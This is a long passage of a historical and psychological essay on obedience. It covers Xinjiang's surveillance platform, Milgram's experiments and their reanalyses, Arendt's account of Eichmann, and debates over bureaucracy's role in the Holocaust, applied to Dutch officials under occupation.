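Seyss-Inquart's order defined who was Jewish before anyone filled in a form, and people could work out their classification from their grandparents' religion. In Xinjiang, by contrast, people often could not tell what would make them suspects. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after his release from a detention centre. Then an alarm went off when he entered a shopping centre, and the police told him they updated the list every day. He had no formal way to see or challenge his record.

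Dutch officials looked for members of a group already defined by law. The IJOP monitored everyone in Xinjiang and flagged suspects based on their behaviour, using rules that mostly did not mention ethnicity or religion. Yet the people held in the mass detentions were Turkic Muslims. Without access to the central system, researchers cannot tell how much of this pattern came from the system's rankings and how much from officials' decisions about whom to detain.

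In Xinjiang, a mismatch between the records and a person's life was itself a reason to investigate, whereas an outdated address on a Dutch card could delay a summons.

People still wrote the rules, visited the homes, chose the punishment and made the arrests. The work was heavy, and one official lamented that colleagues had worked on the platform's tasks until their eyes were red. It was also harder for officers to deceive their superiors. When an Amsterdam policeman falsely reported that nobody was at home, his superior had little to check the report against. In Xinjiang, the app recorded where the officer was when he filed his report, and the platform could show where the family's phones and identity cards had last appeared.

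## Milgram's experiments on obedience

Archives seldom show whether an official complied out of fear, ambition or a habit of obeying. Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, had the Holocaust in mind when he began to study obedience in 1961. In a laboratory, he could change one circumstance at a time and count how many people refused. Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, argued that one person might have thought up the Nazi policies, but that the regime could carry them out on a large scale only because very many people obeyed.

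### The first experiment

Milgram recruited 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven, among them postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. Each man received $4.50, which he could keep whatever happened, for coming to Yale to take part in what he believed was a study of memory. There he met a mild-mannered accountant who seemed to be another volunteer but was working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips read "Teacher", so the volunteer always got that role.

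The experimenter, a stern man in a grey technician's coat, strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and attached an electrode to his wrist. The teacher sat at a machine with 30 switches, from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The labels ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine was a fake, although it gave the teacher a real 45-volt sample shock.

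The teacher read out pairs of words, tested the learner's memory of them and gave him a shock for each wrong answer, moving up one switch each time. The learner deliberately got about three answers in four wrong. He pounded on the wall at 300 volts and again at 315, then fell silent. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer.

When a teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter had four scripted prods, which he used in this order:

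1. "Please continue" or "Please go on."
2. "The experiment requires that you continue."
3. "It is absolutely essential that you continue."
4. "You have no other choice, you must go on."

If the teacher still refused, the session ended.

Of the 40 men, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. Milgram had asked fourteen psychology students to predict the result, and the most pessimistic expected 3 people in 100 to go that far. Nobody stopped before 300 volts. Five men stopped there, and the other nine stopped between 315 and 375. Many of the participants sweated, trembled or dug their fingernails into their flesh, and fourteen had fits of nervous laughter.

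### The variations

Milgram ran 23 versions of the experiment between August 1961 and May 1962. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) checked the results against his handwritten data sheets and pooled 21 of the versions. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 percent) went to 450 volts. The rate varied widely between versions, including among the versions most relevant to administration.

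| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounds on the wall | 26 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room, protests aloud | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Participant holds the learner's hand to a shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and can be reached only by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree | 4 of 20 |
| Two other teachers rebel | 4 of 40 |
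| Participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |
| Someone else presses the switch | 37 of 40 |

The version with two experimenters had two parts. The first ended at 150 volts, so Haslam and colleagues counted only the second. Scientific American reports that nobody reached 450 volts when two authorities argued, but it may be referring to the first part. In both counts, most people stopped once somebody in authority had told them they could.

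The version with the highest rate of obedience is the closest to clerical work. The participant read out the word pairs while another supposed volunteer gave the shocks. The experiment could not go on without the reading, but the reading itself did not hurt anyone. A Dutch clerk who copied addresses for the Security Police was in much the same position, since the police needed the list and other people made the arrests. Only 3 participants refused to go to the end in this version, compared with 15 of 40 when participants had to press the switch themselves and could hear the learner protest. None of the ten textbooks that Haslam and colleagues examined mentioned this version.

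The sample is a single group of 40 people, and the difference is in the same direction as in the Dutch record, where refusal was rare but more common among policemen than among clerks.

A clerk was also further from the victims than Milgram's question-reader, who could still hear the learner. Before the first experiment, Milgram ran a pilot study in which the teacher could not see or hear the learner, and nearly everyone went to 450 volts. Russell (2024) explains in *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies* that Milgram added the learner's pounding on the wall because without it he would have had hardly any refusals to study.

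The result with the absent experimenter is harder to apply to the Dutch case. Only 9 of 40 participants continued to the highest shock after he had left the room. But Dutch municipalities received their instructions by post and nearly always complied, so pressure from a superior standing beside them cannot explain this. Unlike Milgram's participants, who could go home and forget the experimenter, a burgomaster had superiors who would write again if his list didn't arrive.

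Few participants seem to have wanted to hurt the learner. When they could set the voltage themselves, only one of 40 chose the highest voltage. Lentz, by contrast, used his discretion to tighten control over everyone's classification, so the typical participant is a poor model for him.

### Departures from the script

Gina Perry, one of the three researchers behind *Meta-Milgram*, also studied Milgram's papers and recordings at Yale. Russell summarises what she and other archival researchers found. In the early versions, the experimenter ended the session after the fourth prod, as Milgram had described. Later he improvised, and in the version with women he told one participant to continue 26 times. The women's obedience rate, 26 of 40, therefore can't be compared fairly with the men's.

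The researcher Stephen Gibson found five prods that Milgram never published. In one session the experimenter left the room, supposedly to ask the learner whether he was willing to go on.

If the extra urging had any effect, it probably raised the number of people who went to the end. This makes the high figures for the later versions less reliable than the low ones. The objection applies less to the first experiment, which came before most of the improvising.

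Milgram also misled readers about what he told participants afterwards. In his 1963 article he described an interview and "dehoax", but about 600 people left the laboratory believing they had given somebody real shocks. One man checked the obituaries to see whether the learner had died. The staff told most participants only that the shocks had been milder than they seemed, because Milgram feared that word of the deception would spread in New Haven and spoil later sessions.

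### Participants who doubted the shocks

A more serious problem is that some participants suspected a trick. In 1968 the psychologists Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that people would have assumed Yale would not let anyone come to serious harm. Many participants who went to the end said something similar afterwards. Milgram replied that 80.1 percent had told him they fully or probably believed the shocks were real. But these answers are hard to take at face value, because a participant may deny having believed in the shocks to excuse giving them or to avoid admitting that he was fooled.

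Milgram repeated the experiment in a shabby office in Bridgeport, away from Yale, and 19 of 40 participants still went to the end. This suggests that trust in the university was not the main reason people continued, although they may have assumed that any research organisation would protect the learner.

Russell defends the experiments in another way, drawing on earlier work with Robert Gregory. He argues that the experiments could be valid even if participants weren't sure the shocks were real, because they couldn't be sure the shocks were fake either. An uncertain participant could protect the learner by stopping. One suspicious participant did, explaining that he "was not going to take a chance", whether or not the learner was a plant. Uncertain participants who continued were willing to risk the learner's safety.

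This is a good reply, but it means the experiments show how many people will risk torturing a stranger when a respectable institution seems to vouch for the outcome, not how many will do so knowingly. That is arguably closer to the position of a Dutch clerk in 1941, who had not been told what the lists would lead to. But the clerk had much less reason to trust the Security Police than a volunteer had to trust a university.

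### Partial replications

Psychologists can no longer repeat the full experiment because of the distress it causes, so in *Replicating Milgram* (2009) the American psychologist Jerry Burger stopped at 150 volts. According to FORRT's open textbook chapter *Obedience to Authority*, the learner demands to be let out at 150 volts in the versions where he protests. In the version Burger followed, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants went past 150 volts, and 26 of those 33 continued to 450 volts.

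Burger screened out volunteers who might find the session too stressful and told the rest three times that they could leave and keep their money. After hearing the learner demand to be released, 28 of 40 were ready to go on, slightly fewer than the 33 of 40 in Milgram's experiment. In a second condition, participants first saw another supposed volunteer refuse to continue, but 19 of 30 still went on. Refusals had a much greater effect in Milgram's laboratory, perhaps partly because two supposed volunteers refused and both stayed in the room.

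In Poland, Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues used a similar shortened procedure in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?* (2017). Of 80 participants, half of them women, 72 pressed the tenth switch, which was marked 150 volts.

The same laboratory recently tested whether people obey less when they feel responsible for the learner. In *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025), half of the 80 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before testing him, and the other half only tested him. Of the 40 who had taught him, 31 pressed the tenth switch, compared with 36 of the 40 who had not. This difference could easily be due to chance. Those who had taught him needed more prods from the experimenter, and that difference was statistically significant, so a few minutes of contact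 may have made people more reluctant without making many of them refuse.

Stopping at 150 volts limits what any of these studies can show. Had Milgram stopped his first experiment there, he would have recorded 40 obedient participants out of 40 and missed all fourteen refusals. The Polish figures are also not directly comparable with Burger's. Burger counted people as obedient only if they were ready to continue after the learner had demanded his release, while Grzyb and Dolinski removed that demand in the 2025 study. The replications show that most people today will obey up to 150 volts, even after being told repeatedly that they may leave. Any estimate of how many would continue to the final shock is an extrapolation from Milgram's own sessions.

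### The agentic state

In a 1974 book, Milgram explained his results by what he called the agentic state. A person in this state no longer feels responsible for what he does and sees himself as "an instrument carrying out the wishes of others" (quoted in Birney, Reicher and colleagues, 2022, *Engaged followership and toxic science*). He may try hard to do the job well, but he lets the person in charge decide whether to do it. Weber had asked officials to act in much this way as a duty, whereas Milgram thought ordinary people slipped into the agentic state when they entered a hierarchy.

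Birney and colleagues object that participants were plainly aware of the learner's suffering and sensitive to it. This is evidence that participants were not in a trance, but it is not decisive evidence against Milgram's theory, because a person can be upset by an act and still think someone else is responsible for it.

Milgram's own data on responsibility are more damaging to his theory of the agentic state. After the session he asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had refused to go on held themselves mainly responsible, while those who had gone to 450 volts gave the experimenter only slightly more responsibility than themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the theory, reply that people may have begun to blame themselves only after they left the machine. That is possible, but it would also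 mean that the best available measurement cannot confirm the theory.

The prods are another difficulty for the idea that participants saw themselves as the experimenter's instruments. If they did, they should have responded at least as well to an order as to a request. But only the fourth prod, which told participants they had "no other choice", is plainly an order, and according to Grzyb and Dolinski it always led to refusal, while the politer ones generally worked. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that a polite request from someone in authority can have the force of a command, as it often does in an office. They also argue that the fourth prod contradicted a promise that participants could withdraw at any time. Modern replications include this promise, but Milgram's 1963 article mentions only that participants could keep the money.

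The order of the prods is a better reason for caution. Only people who had resisted the first three heard the fourth prod, and they were the most likely to refuse whatever the experimenter said next. The fourth prod's failure is therefore weak evidence that orders in general make people less willing to continue.

David Kaposi, a social psychologist at the Open University, found a similar pattern in 140 recorded sessions. According to The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, the experimenter used that phrase almost three times as often as all the other prods combined, and participants nearly always went on. When the experimenter tried to argue with them, they tended to leave. He almost never tried to inspire or threaten them.

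### Engaged followership

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think obedience is the wrong word for what Milgram observed. In *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity* (2012), they argue that people do harm when they identify with an authority who presents vicious acts as virtuous. They call this engaged followership. On this view, Milgram's participants continued because they believed in science and wanted to help the experimenter, and stopped when they identified more with the learner. This would explain why "The experiment requires that you continue" worked better than a direct order.

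To test this, Reicher, Haslam and a colleague described 15 of Milgram's versions to psychologists and students, and asked how far a participant in each would identify with the experimenter and with the learner. More people had obeyed in the versions where the raters expected them to identify with the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski note that one of the best-known versions had one of the highest rates of obedience, even though the psychologists expected its participants to identify more with the learner. One exception does not refute the correlation, but the ratings also came from people imagining the sessions decades later.

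Experiments have given the theory mixed support. Birney and colleagues had people do an online task modelled on Milgram's, which they described as either neuroscience or social science. They expected people to go further for neuroscience because it looks more like "real" science. People did so in the first two studies but not the third. In another experiment, which Grzyb and Dolinski cite against the theory, people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test.

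A recent analysis of the recordings is also hard to reconcile with a commitment to science. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes the analysis, in which Kaposi and David Sumeghy studied 136 sessions. For each shock, the teacher was supposed to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. None of the participants who went to 450 volts completed every step every time. They left out or spoiled at least one step in 48.4 percent of their sequences, most often by reading the next question while the learner was screaming and could not have heard it. The experimenter rarely corrected them.

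Participants who eventually refused made such errors in only 30.6 percent of the sequences they completed. Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the supposed scientific procedure had collapsed, leaving only senseless violence. But errors became much more common once the learner began to protest loudly, and people who quit completed fewer sequences after that point. The gap in error rates may therefore partly reflect how long each person continued. The recordings also cannot show whether people skipped steps out of panic, forgetfulness or indifference.

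These participants were unlike the Dutch officials who chased missing initials and corrected children's forms. Engaged followership doesn't explain the sloppy participants well, but it fits Lentz. *Shock Treatment* (Haslam, Reicher and Millard, 2015) relies partly on historical research that describes Nazi functionaries as knowing what they were doing, believing in it and finding creative ways to do it. Haslam, Reicher and Millard think this research undermines both Milgram's account and Hannah Arendt's portrait of Adolf Eichmann, which had seemed to support Milgram.

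There may be no single explanation for why participants continued. *Multiple compliant processes* (Hollander and Turowetz, 2018) makes this objection in reply to Haslam and Reicher. Interviews after the sessions support it, because participants gave many different reasons. People also responded differently to the same pressure. Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Milgram Experiment in Authoritarian Times* describes one participant who defied the experimenter, a Dutch immigrant whom Milgram called Jan Rensaleer.

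Some participants may have obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. Milgram noted that they feared seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off in front of the experimenter. According to figures that Grzyb and Dolinski cite, an average of about 11 percent continued to the end in versions where people could stop without a direct clash, compared with about 55 percent in the other versions.

This would also fit the Utrecht policemen. Most of them withdrew their objections once their chief called them together, although he had also threatened to dismiss them.

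### From the laboratory to the Holocaust

Milgram's sessions lasted about an hour, and participants had seconds to decide about each shock, whereas Dutch officials took part in the persecution for almost three years. They could think about an instruction overnight, discuss it with colleagues or, like the Catholic inspectors in Rotterdam, consult a bishop. Surprise and momentum may explain why a volunteer continued to 450 volts, but they cannot explain why a municipality supplied a second list more than a year after the first.

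The gradual increase in shocks is a closer parallel to what Dutch officials did. Each switch was only 15 volts above the last, so a participant who had accepted one shock had no obvious place to stop. Dutch officials likewise began by filling in a form about their own descent and only later supplied lists and made arrests. Anyone who objected late had to ask himself why he had not objected earlier.

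Milgram's orders and the occupiers' orders had very different purposes. Milgram's participants believed they were helping to improve teaching. The experimenter assured them that the shocks would cause no permanent damage, and the learner appeared to be a volunteer. The occupiers, by contrast, persecuted Jews openly. Officials may not have known about the death camps, but they could hardly have believed that the measures were meant to help the people on the lists. Most participants might have refused at once if the experimenter had told them he wanted to hurt the learner because of his ancestry.

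Another difference is that Milgram's participants groaned and trembled in distress, while Lentz was delighted when the Germans praised his office. An explanation of how people act against their conscience is of little use for understanding Lentz, whose conscience seems untroubled. It is more useful for understanding the Utrecht policemen who objected and then gave way.

Milgram's participants would have lost nothing by leaving, not even their $4.50, whereas a Dutch policeman who refused an order could lose his job or, in some cases, his freedom. This difference makes Milgram's results more relevant to officials, because if most people comply even when they risk nothing by refusing, fear may not be the main reason officials comply, even where the danger is real.

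Officials also achieved less by refusing than Milgram's participants did. A participant who stopped ended the session and kept the learner safe, but if a Dutch policeman refused to make an arrest, his superiors could send somebody else. An official could therefore tell himself that if he refused, he would lose his post and save nobody, an excuse that Milgram's participants did not have.

### Russell's argument about the division of labour

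In *Understanding Willing Participants* (2018), Nestar Russell compares Milgram's experiments with the Holocaust, looking at how Milgram organised his research as well as how participants behaved. He argues that in both cases the organisers divided a harmful project into parts, so that each contributor could regard somebody else as responsible, and improved their methods by trial and error until people found it easier to take part.

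The history of the experiments gives this argument some support. Milgram told the National Science Foundation that his pilot studies had caused "extreme tension". Before confirming his grant, the foundation wanted to know who would be responsible if participants were harmed, and its lawyer thought Yale would be. A waiver of any legal claim by participants protected Yale. The experimenter handed them this form with their payment and called it a standard clearance. According to Russell, the institutions wanted to share in famous research without being held responsible for its effects.

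Milgram also adjusted the procedure to make continuing less stressful. He put a wall between teacher and learner after noticing that people in an early pilot looked away as they gave the shock. Russell considers the shock machine the most powerful influence on the results, because pressing a switch takes much less effort than hitting somebody.

Dutch officials similarly passed responsibility up to their superiors. Even one intermediary can make a large difference, as in the version of the experiment where 37 of 40 participants stayed to the end.

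Milgram's assistants knew that nobody was receiving dangerous shocks, which made their part much easier to justify. Dutch clerks, registrars and policemen already had separate jobs before the Germans arrived, so nobody had divided their work to make persecution less stressful. The division of labour can help explain how a clerk in The Hague took part in mass murder, but it explains much less about the men who shot people in eastern Europe.

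## Eichmann and Arendt's account of obedience

Adolf Eichmann ran section IV B 4 of the Reich Security Head Office, the Berlin headquarters of the Security Police, and organised the deportation of Jews from much of Europe. He worked mostly at a desk, but unlike a clerk in The Hague, who could tell himself that he only kept records, Eichmann knew where the trains went and had visited killing sites.

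Hannah Arendt, a German-Jewish political theorist who had fled Germany in 1933, reported on Adolf Eichmann's trial for the *New Yorker*. Her book *Eichmann in Jerusalem* (Arendt, 1963) made him the best-known example of an official who does great wrong without wicked motives. Many readers took it as a study of blind obedience, but Arendt denied that obedience explains or excuses what officials do.

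### Eichmann's work and his plea

Eichmann was a travelling salesman for an oil company in Austria when he joined the Nazi party and the SS in 1932. He later organised the forced emigration of Jews from Vienna. When the regime turned from expulsion to murder, he used the same skills for deportation. He sent out the invitations to the Wannsee Conference and kept the minutes. In Hungary in 1944, 147 trains took away 434,351 people in less than two months. After Allied bombing disabled the railways, he had Jews march from Budapest to the Austrian border.

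Eichmann had less control in the Netherlands, where Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, preferred to work through Hanns Rauter. Eichmann complained that other authorities were doing his office's job.

Israeli agents seized Adolf Eichmann near Buenos Aires in May 1960, and his trial opened in Jerusalem on 11 April 1961. He pleaded "not guilty in the sense of the indictment" to each of the fifteen counts. Arendt noted that nobody in court asked him in what sense he thought he was guilty.

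Arendt pieced together Eichmann's view of his own guilt from his statements. He said he had never killed anyone or ordered a killing, and would admit only to "aiding and abetting" what he called one of the greatest crimes in history. He accepted that he had acted on purpose, but denied acting from base motives or knowing at the time that his acts were criminal, because Hitler's word had the force of law. He said he would have had a bad conscience only if he had failed to carry out his orders. The court convicted him, and Israel hanged him in 1962.

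### Thoughtlessness

The prosecutor, Gideon Hausner, described Eichmann as a sadistic monster. Arendt thought the evidence pointed to someone more ordinary. Half a dozen psychiatrists had reportedly found him normal, though Hausner later claimed they had found a man with an urge to kill.

Arendt was struck by how Eichmann talked. He confided in the police officer who questioned him, a German Jew, and explained repeatedly why it was not his fault that he had never risen above lieutenant colonel. It apparently did not occur to him how this would sound to the officer. At the gallows he said he did not believe in life after death, then told the witnesses that they would all meet again and that he would not forget Germany, Argentina and Austria. Arendt thought he was reciting stock funeral phrases and had forgotten that he was the one about to die.

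Arendt called Eichmann's inability to consider anything from another person's point of view "thoughtlessness." She distinguished it from stupidity, since he could plan complicated operations. Public Seminar's *Arendt, Eichmann and Thoughtlessness* (2015) argues that "the banality of evil" refers only to this thoughtlessness. The phrase appears just once in the main text and once in the postscript. Arendt did not mean that the crime was commonplace, and she rejected the claim that there is an Eichmann in everyone.

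Arendt had formed a view of men like Eichmann before she came to Jerusalem, however. Parvikko (2021), in *Arendt, Eichmann and the Politics of the Past*, shows that soon after the war she was describing the typical Nazi criminal as a normal family man who wanted a career and a decent living. She had never seen one in person, and Eichmann may have looked to her like the man she expected.

### Duty and the law

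During the police interrogation, Eichmann said that he had lived by the philosopher Immanuel Kant's idea of duty. Later, at his trial, a judge asked him to explain, and he gave a roughly correct version of Kant's categorical imperative, the rule that people should act only on principles that could become laws for everyone. A thief fails this test because he cannot want a law that lets others rob him. Eichmann added that he had stopped living by Kant's principles when he took on the murder of the Jews, because he was no longer master of his own deeds.

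Arendt thought Eichmann had distorted Kant's rule. In his version, people should act as if their principles were those of the country's lawgiver, who in Germany was Hitler. Hans Frank, who governed occupied Poland, had published a similar rule in 1942, telling people to act so that the Führer would approve if he knew. Brunner (1996), in *Eichmann, Arendt and Freud in Jerusalem*, calls the version Arendt describes a grotesque inversion of Kant. Kant expected people to find the moral law by their own reason, but Eichmann kept only the idea that a good citizen does more than the law literally demands and adopts its purpose as his own.

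In 1944 Himmler, hoping to bargain with the Allies, ordered an end to the deportations from Hungary. Eichmann obstructed the order and threatened to ask Hitler for a new decision. The judges considered the telegram reporting this threat more damning than a hundred witnesses, and took it as evidence of fanaticism. Arendt thought Eichmann regarded Himmler's order as illegal because it contradicted Hitler's will. The telegram fits both explanations, but not the claim that Eichmann simply did whatever his superiors told him.

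### Obedience as support

Arendt developed her view of obedience in the 1964 essay *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, which the *Montréal Review* republished in 2023. Defendants in the post-war trials often said that they had been cogs in a machine and that somebody else would have done the same work. Arendt accepted this as a description of how a bureaucracy runs. She called bureaucracy the rule of nobody because officials routinely pass responsibility from one office to the next. But a court tries a person, and it can ask him why he became a cog or remained one.

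The defendants' other argument was that no state can survive without obedience. Arendt replied that they had confused obedience with consent. A child or slave who refuses to cooperate is helpless, but a political leader becomes helpless if enough people refuse, since nobody can accomplish anything large alone. An adult who says he obeyed a government has therefore supported it. She wanted courts to ask "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?" She had already written in her book that "in politics obedience and support are the same".

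Arendt held that people who follow orders remain responsible, whatever they feel. She is commonly misread on this point. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Obedience and Political Affairs* (2014) observes that many people took her to mean that totalitarian rule had reduced individuals to puppets. Psychologists have also paired her Eichmann with Milgram's participants, but Milgram was explaining why people who follow orders stop feeling responsible.

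"Support" can mean helping a policy or approving of it, and Arendt's argument needs only the first meaning. A clerk who disapproves of a policy but whose work keeps it going still owes a reason for doing that work, and "I was told to" only restates that he did it. Fear is a better reason, but Arendt held that a threat to someone's life may excuse a crime legally without justifying it morally.

Arendt does not use her terms entirely consistently. In an essay on authority in *Between Past and Future*, she wrote that "authority always demands obedience" and distinguished authority from both force and persuasion. The two essays are compatible only because she thought the modern world had largely lost this kind of authority, so a twentieth-century official could not appeal to it.

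Arendt also rejected the excuse that officials had stayed in their posts to prevent something worse. Her example was Hans Globke, who had co-written a harsh commentary on the Nuremberg Laws and later became one of the West German chancellor's closest advisers. A German newspaper looked for a measure he had softened and found a decree that required Czech women who wanted to marry German soldiers to submit photographs of themselves in bathing suits. Globke explained that they had previously had to be photographed naked.

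Arendt thought the regime also used the argument for the lesser evil as a tool. It introduced anti-Jewish measures gradually, and people accepted each one because refusing might make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. The Dutch secretaries-general did much the same, from the declaration of descent to the deportations.

Denmark was Arendt's best evidence that withholding support can work. Danish officials warned they would resign over any anti-Jewish measure, and they refused to give up either Danish Jews or stateless refugees from Germany. By 1943 some of the German officials stationed there were obstructing orders from Berlin. Arendt thought open resistance had changed their minds. But the war was also turning against Germany, and Denmark had kept its own government until that August, which gave its officials bargaining power that Dutch officials lacked.

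### The Eichmann of the Argentine recordings

Arendt believed Eichmann when he said he had nothing against Jews. In the postscript to her book she wrote that, apart from looking after his career, "he had no motives at all". Historians have since made this hard to accept.

*Eichmann Before Jerusalem* (2011), by the German philosopher and historian Bettina Stangneth, examines the papers and recordings from Eichmann's years in hiding. In 1957 he spent months in Buenos Aires discussing the genocide with Willem Sassen, a Dutch journalist and former SS man, and a circle of sympathisers. He told them that he had not merely taken orders, and that he regretted that the Germans had not killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted as enemies. Stangneth concludes that he played the dull functionary in Jerusalem to save his life. Arendt had seen published extracts from the interviews and about seventy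 pages of Eichmann's notes for them, but not the full record.

Eichmann had reasons to put on an act in Argentina too, since he was a braggart trying to impress old Nazis. But his boasts there fit what he did in Hungary better than his modesty in court does.

In his 2004 biography, David Cesarani argues that Eichmann had an ordinary upbringing and was not driven by hatred from the start, but gradually learned to see Jews as an enemy while working for the SS in the 1930s and then chose to take part in genocide. Cesarani also points out that Arendt was absent for most of Eichmann's testimony. She relied on the transcripts, which record his clichés well but show less of how he behaved under cross-examination.

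Yaacov Lozowick, a former director of the archives at Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, studied Eichmann's whole department in *Hitler's Bureaucrats* (2002). He had expected to confirm Arendt's thesis, but found desk officers who understood the purpose of their work, thought hard about it and kept looking for ways to do more. He compared them to mountaineers, who reach a summit only through deliberate effort.

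The American historian Christopher Browning argues that Arendt had an important idea but chose the wrong example. He thinks Eichmann fooled her partly because so many other perpetrators really were the kind of man he pretended to be. Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) studies a German reserve police battalion that was sent to shoot about 1,500 Jews in the Polish village of Józefów in July 1942. Its commander offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward at once, though others dropped out after the shooting began.

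If Eichmann was putting on an act, Arendt's portrait of him is wrong as biography. Her claim about support does not depend on that portrait, because a man who only pretended to be a cog is at least as responsible as one who believed he was. He might also still have been thoughtless in her sense, since a fanatic can be just as incapable of seeing things from his victims' side. But if "thoughtlessness" describes both the fanatic and the indifferent careerist, it no longer explains why either acted.

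Modern law normally requires that a criminal meant to do wrong. Arendt thought the Third Reich had made it almost impossible for Eichmann to know that he was doing wrong, so she wanted the judges to condemn him for what he had carried out, whatever he had thought or intended. The Argentine recordings are evidence of his intent, so condemning him does not require this departure from ordinary law. The departure matters more for minor officials, whose thoughts nobody recorded.

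### The Jewish councils

Arendt's few pages on the Jewish councils caused as much anger as her portrait of Eichmann. She wrote that recognised Jewish leaders almost everywhere had cooperated with the Nazis in some way. She argued that if the Jews had been leaderless, there would have been chaos and misery, but the number of dead would hardly have been between four and a half and six million.

Part of her evidence came from Theresienstadt, a ghetto and camp north of Prague. The SS decided how many people to deport and set general rules about age, sex and origin. The Jewish administration chose most of the names. Leo Baeck, a former chief rabbi of Berlin, knew about the gassing at Auschwitz. He told nobody because he thought knowing would make it harder to wait for death, and some prisoners then volunteered for Auschwitz.

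Arendt compared survival figures for Dutch Jews supplied by Loe de Jong. Of 103,000 Jews deported from the Netherlands to the death camps, 519 returned. Of the 20,000 to 25,000 who went into hiding, about 10,000 survived. She inferred that roughly half of the victims might have lived if they had ignored the Jewish councils.

The inference is weak. People who hid were more likely to have money and non-Jewish friends, and there were not enough hiding places for everybody. In the Netherlands the municipalities also supplied the addresses, so the Germans could have sent summonses without a Jewish Council. In the occupied Soviet Union, German units often shot whole communities before a council had done much. In his 1972 study of the eastern European councils, the historian Isaiah Trunk concluded that their participation in the deportations made no substantial difference to the final outcome there.

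Other critics objected to her judgment of the leaders themselves. *Eichmann in Jerusalem by Hannah Arendt* (Gochberg, 2022) reports that they thought she had played down the extreme circumstances the victims faced. Gershom Scholem, a scholar of Jewish mysticism and an old friend, wrote to her in 1963 that he would not presume to judge, because he had not been there. Arendt answered in the 1964 essay that neither historians nor courts could work if only eyewitnesses were allowed to judge.

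Some accusations against Arendt were false. In his introduction to a 2006 edition of her book, the Israeli writer Amos Elon notes that people accused her of blaming the victims for failing to resist. In fact, she had attacked Hausner for asking survivors why they had not rebelled. She told Scholem that resistance had been impossible, but that the leaders could have chosen to do nothing. That criticism is fair when applied to a council that chose names for deportation knowing the destination, but it is much harsher on leaders who were still guessing what the Germans intended and who expected reprisals against their whole community if they stopped work.

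### The dispute over bureaucracy

Arendt preferred the term "administrative massacres" to "genocide", because whole peoples had been destroyed since ancient times. In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that modern bureaucracy makes mass murder possible on a vast scale, though it does not cause it by itself. Each official handles a small part of the work, sees little of its effect, and judges himself by whether he has done the task correctly. He comes to see the people concerned as entries on a form.

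The Dutch evidence fits this fairly well, since clerks refused less often than policemen. But distance is not necessary for people to take part in killing. The men at Józefów shot their victims at close range, and most of them had a chance to decline.

Paul du Gay, a British sociologist, defends officials against Bauman in *In Praise of Bureaucracy* (2000). He regards Weber's impartial official as a moral achievement, because he keeps his private enthusiasms out of his work and does not favour his own religion or party. Du Gay thinks Bauman blames this tradition for the crimes of a regime that despised it. A law of April 1933 removed Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, and from 1934 officials had to swear personal loyalty to Hitler.

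Historians of Nazi rule give du Gay considerable support. Ian Kershaw argues that Hitler often set only general aims, and that officials and party leaders competed to guess what he wanted. People gained influence by proposing harsher measures before anyone ordered them. Kershaw calls this "working towards the Führer", a phrase from a Nazi official's 1934 speech.

Arendt's own material also suggests that officials did more than obey orders. Eichmann described "complete chaos" in which the Foreign Office, the army, regional party leaders and rival police chiefs all issued their own orders about the Jews. At Wannsee, the senior civil servants went further than agreeing to the plan, and Josef Bühler, Frank's deputy, asked for the killing to start in occupied Poland, where transport would be no problem. Frank's version of the categorical imperative was practically an instruction to take the initiative.

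This is a good reply to Bauman about German officials, but it is weaker for Dutch ones, because most of them kept their posts, rules and filing systems and applied the registration order to everyone it covered. An official can apply a discriminatory rule impartially. Du Gay could answer that sorting residents by ancestry already violated the spirit of an impartial service, but that requires a judgment about the content of the order, which procedural rules do not provide.

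### A registry clerk in 1941

Arendt would have asked the clerk who attached the "J" tab to Roza's card whether he could live with himself afterwards. She thought the Germans who refused to take part in Nazi crimes had asked themselves this question, and had not expected their refusal to change anything. She accepted powerlessness as an excuse for failing to stop a crime but not for joining in, so she would not have excused the clerk on the grounds that a colleague could attach the tab instead.

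It is less clear how much Arendt would have asked a registry clerk to give up. In her 1964 essay, she wrote that only people who withdrew from public life altogether avoided complicity in a totalitarian state. Applied strictly, this would have required the clerk to leave the registry, including the work of recording births and deaths. A clerk in an occupied country might reasonably have thought it enough to refuse the tabs.

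Bauman's argument implies that the clerk should have asked what would happen to Roza before asking whether her form was complete. In February 1941 he could not have known about the death camps, but he knew that the occupiers had just dismissed his Jewish colleagues. People came to the town hall to register, so he may have seen Roza in person, but that might not have been enough to make him ask.

On du Gay's view, the official should have objected through the proper channels, because the order made him treat residents unequally. His objection would eventually have reached Frederiks, who had issued the decree on the tabs. After that, an official who would not act on his private conscience had to comply or resign.

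Historians of Nazi rule describe what officials did and do not prescribe duties, but their work suggests a smaller demand on an official, that he do no more than the order required. Lentz would have failed even this test, as did the clerk in Amsterdam who changed the answers on the orphan Hans's form. The clerk could have sent the form to The Hague unchanged and waited to see whether anybody asked about it.

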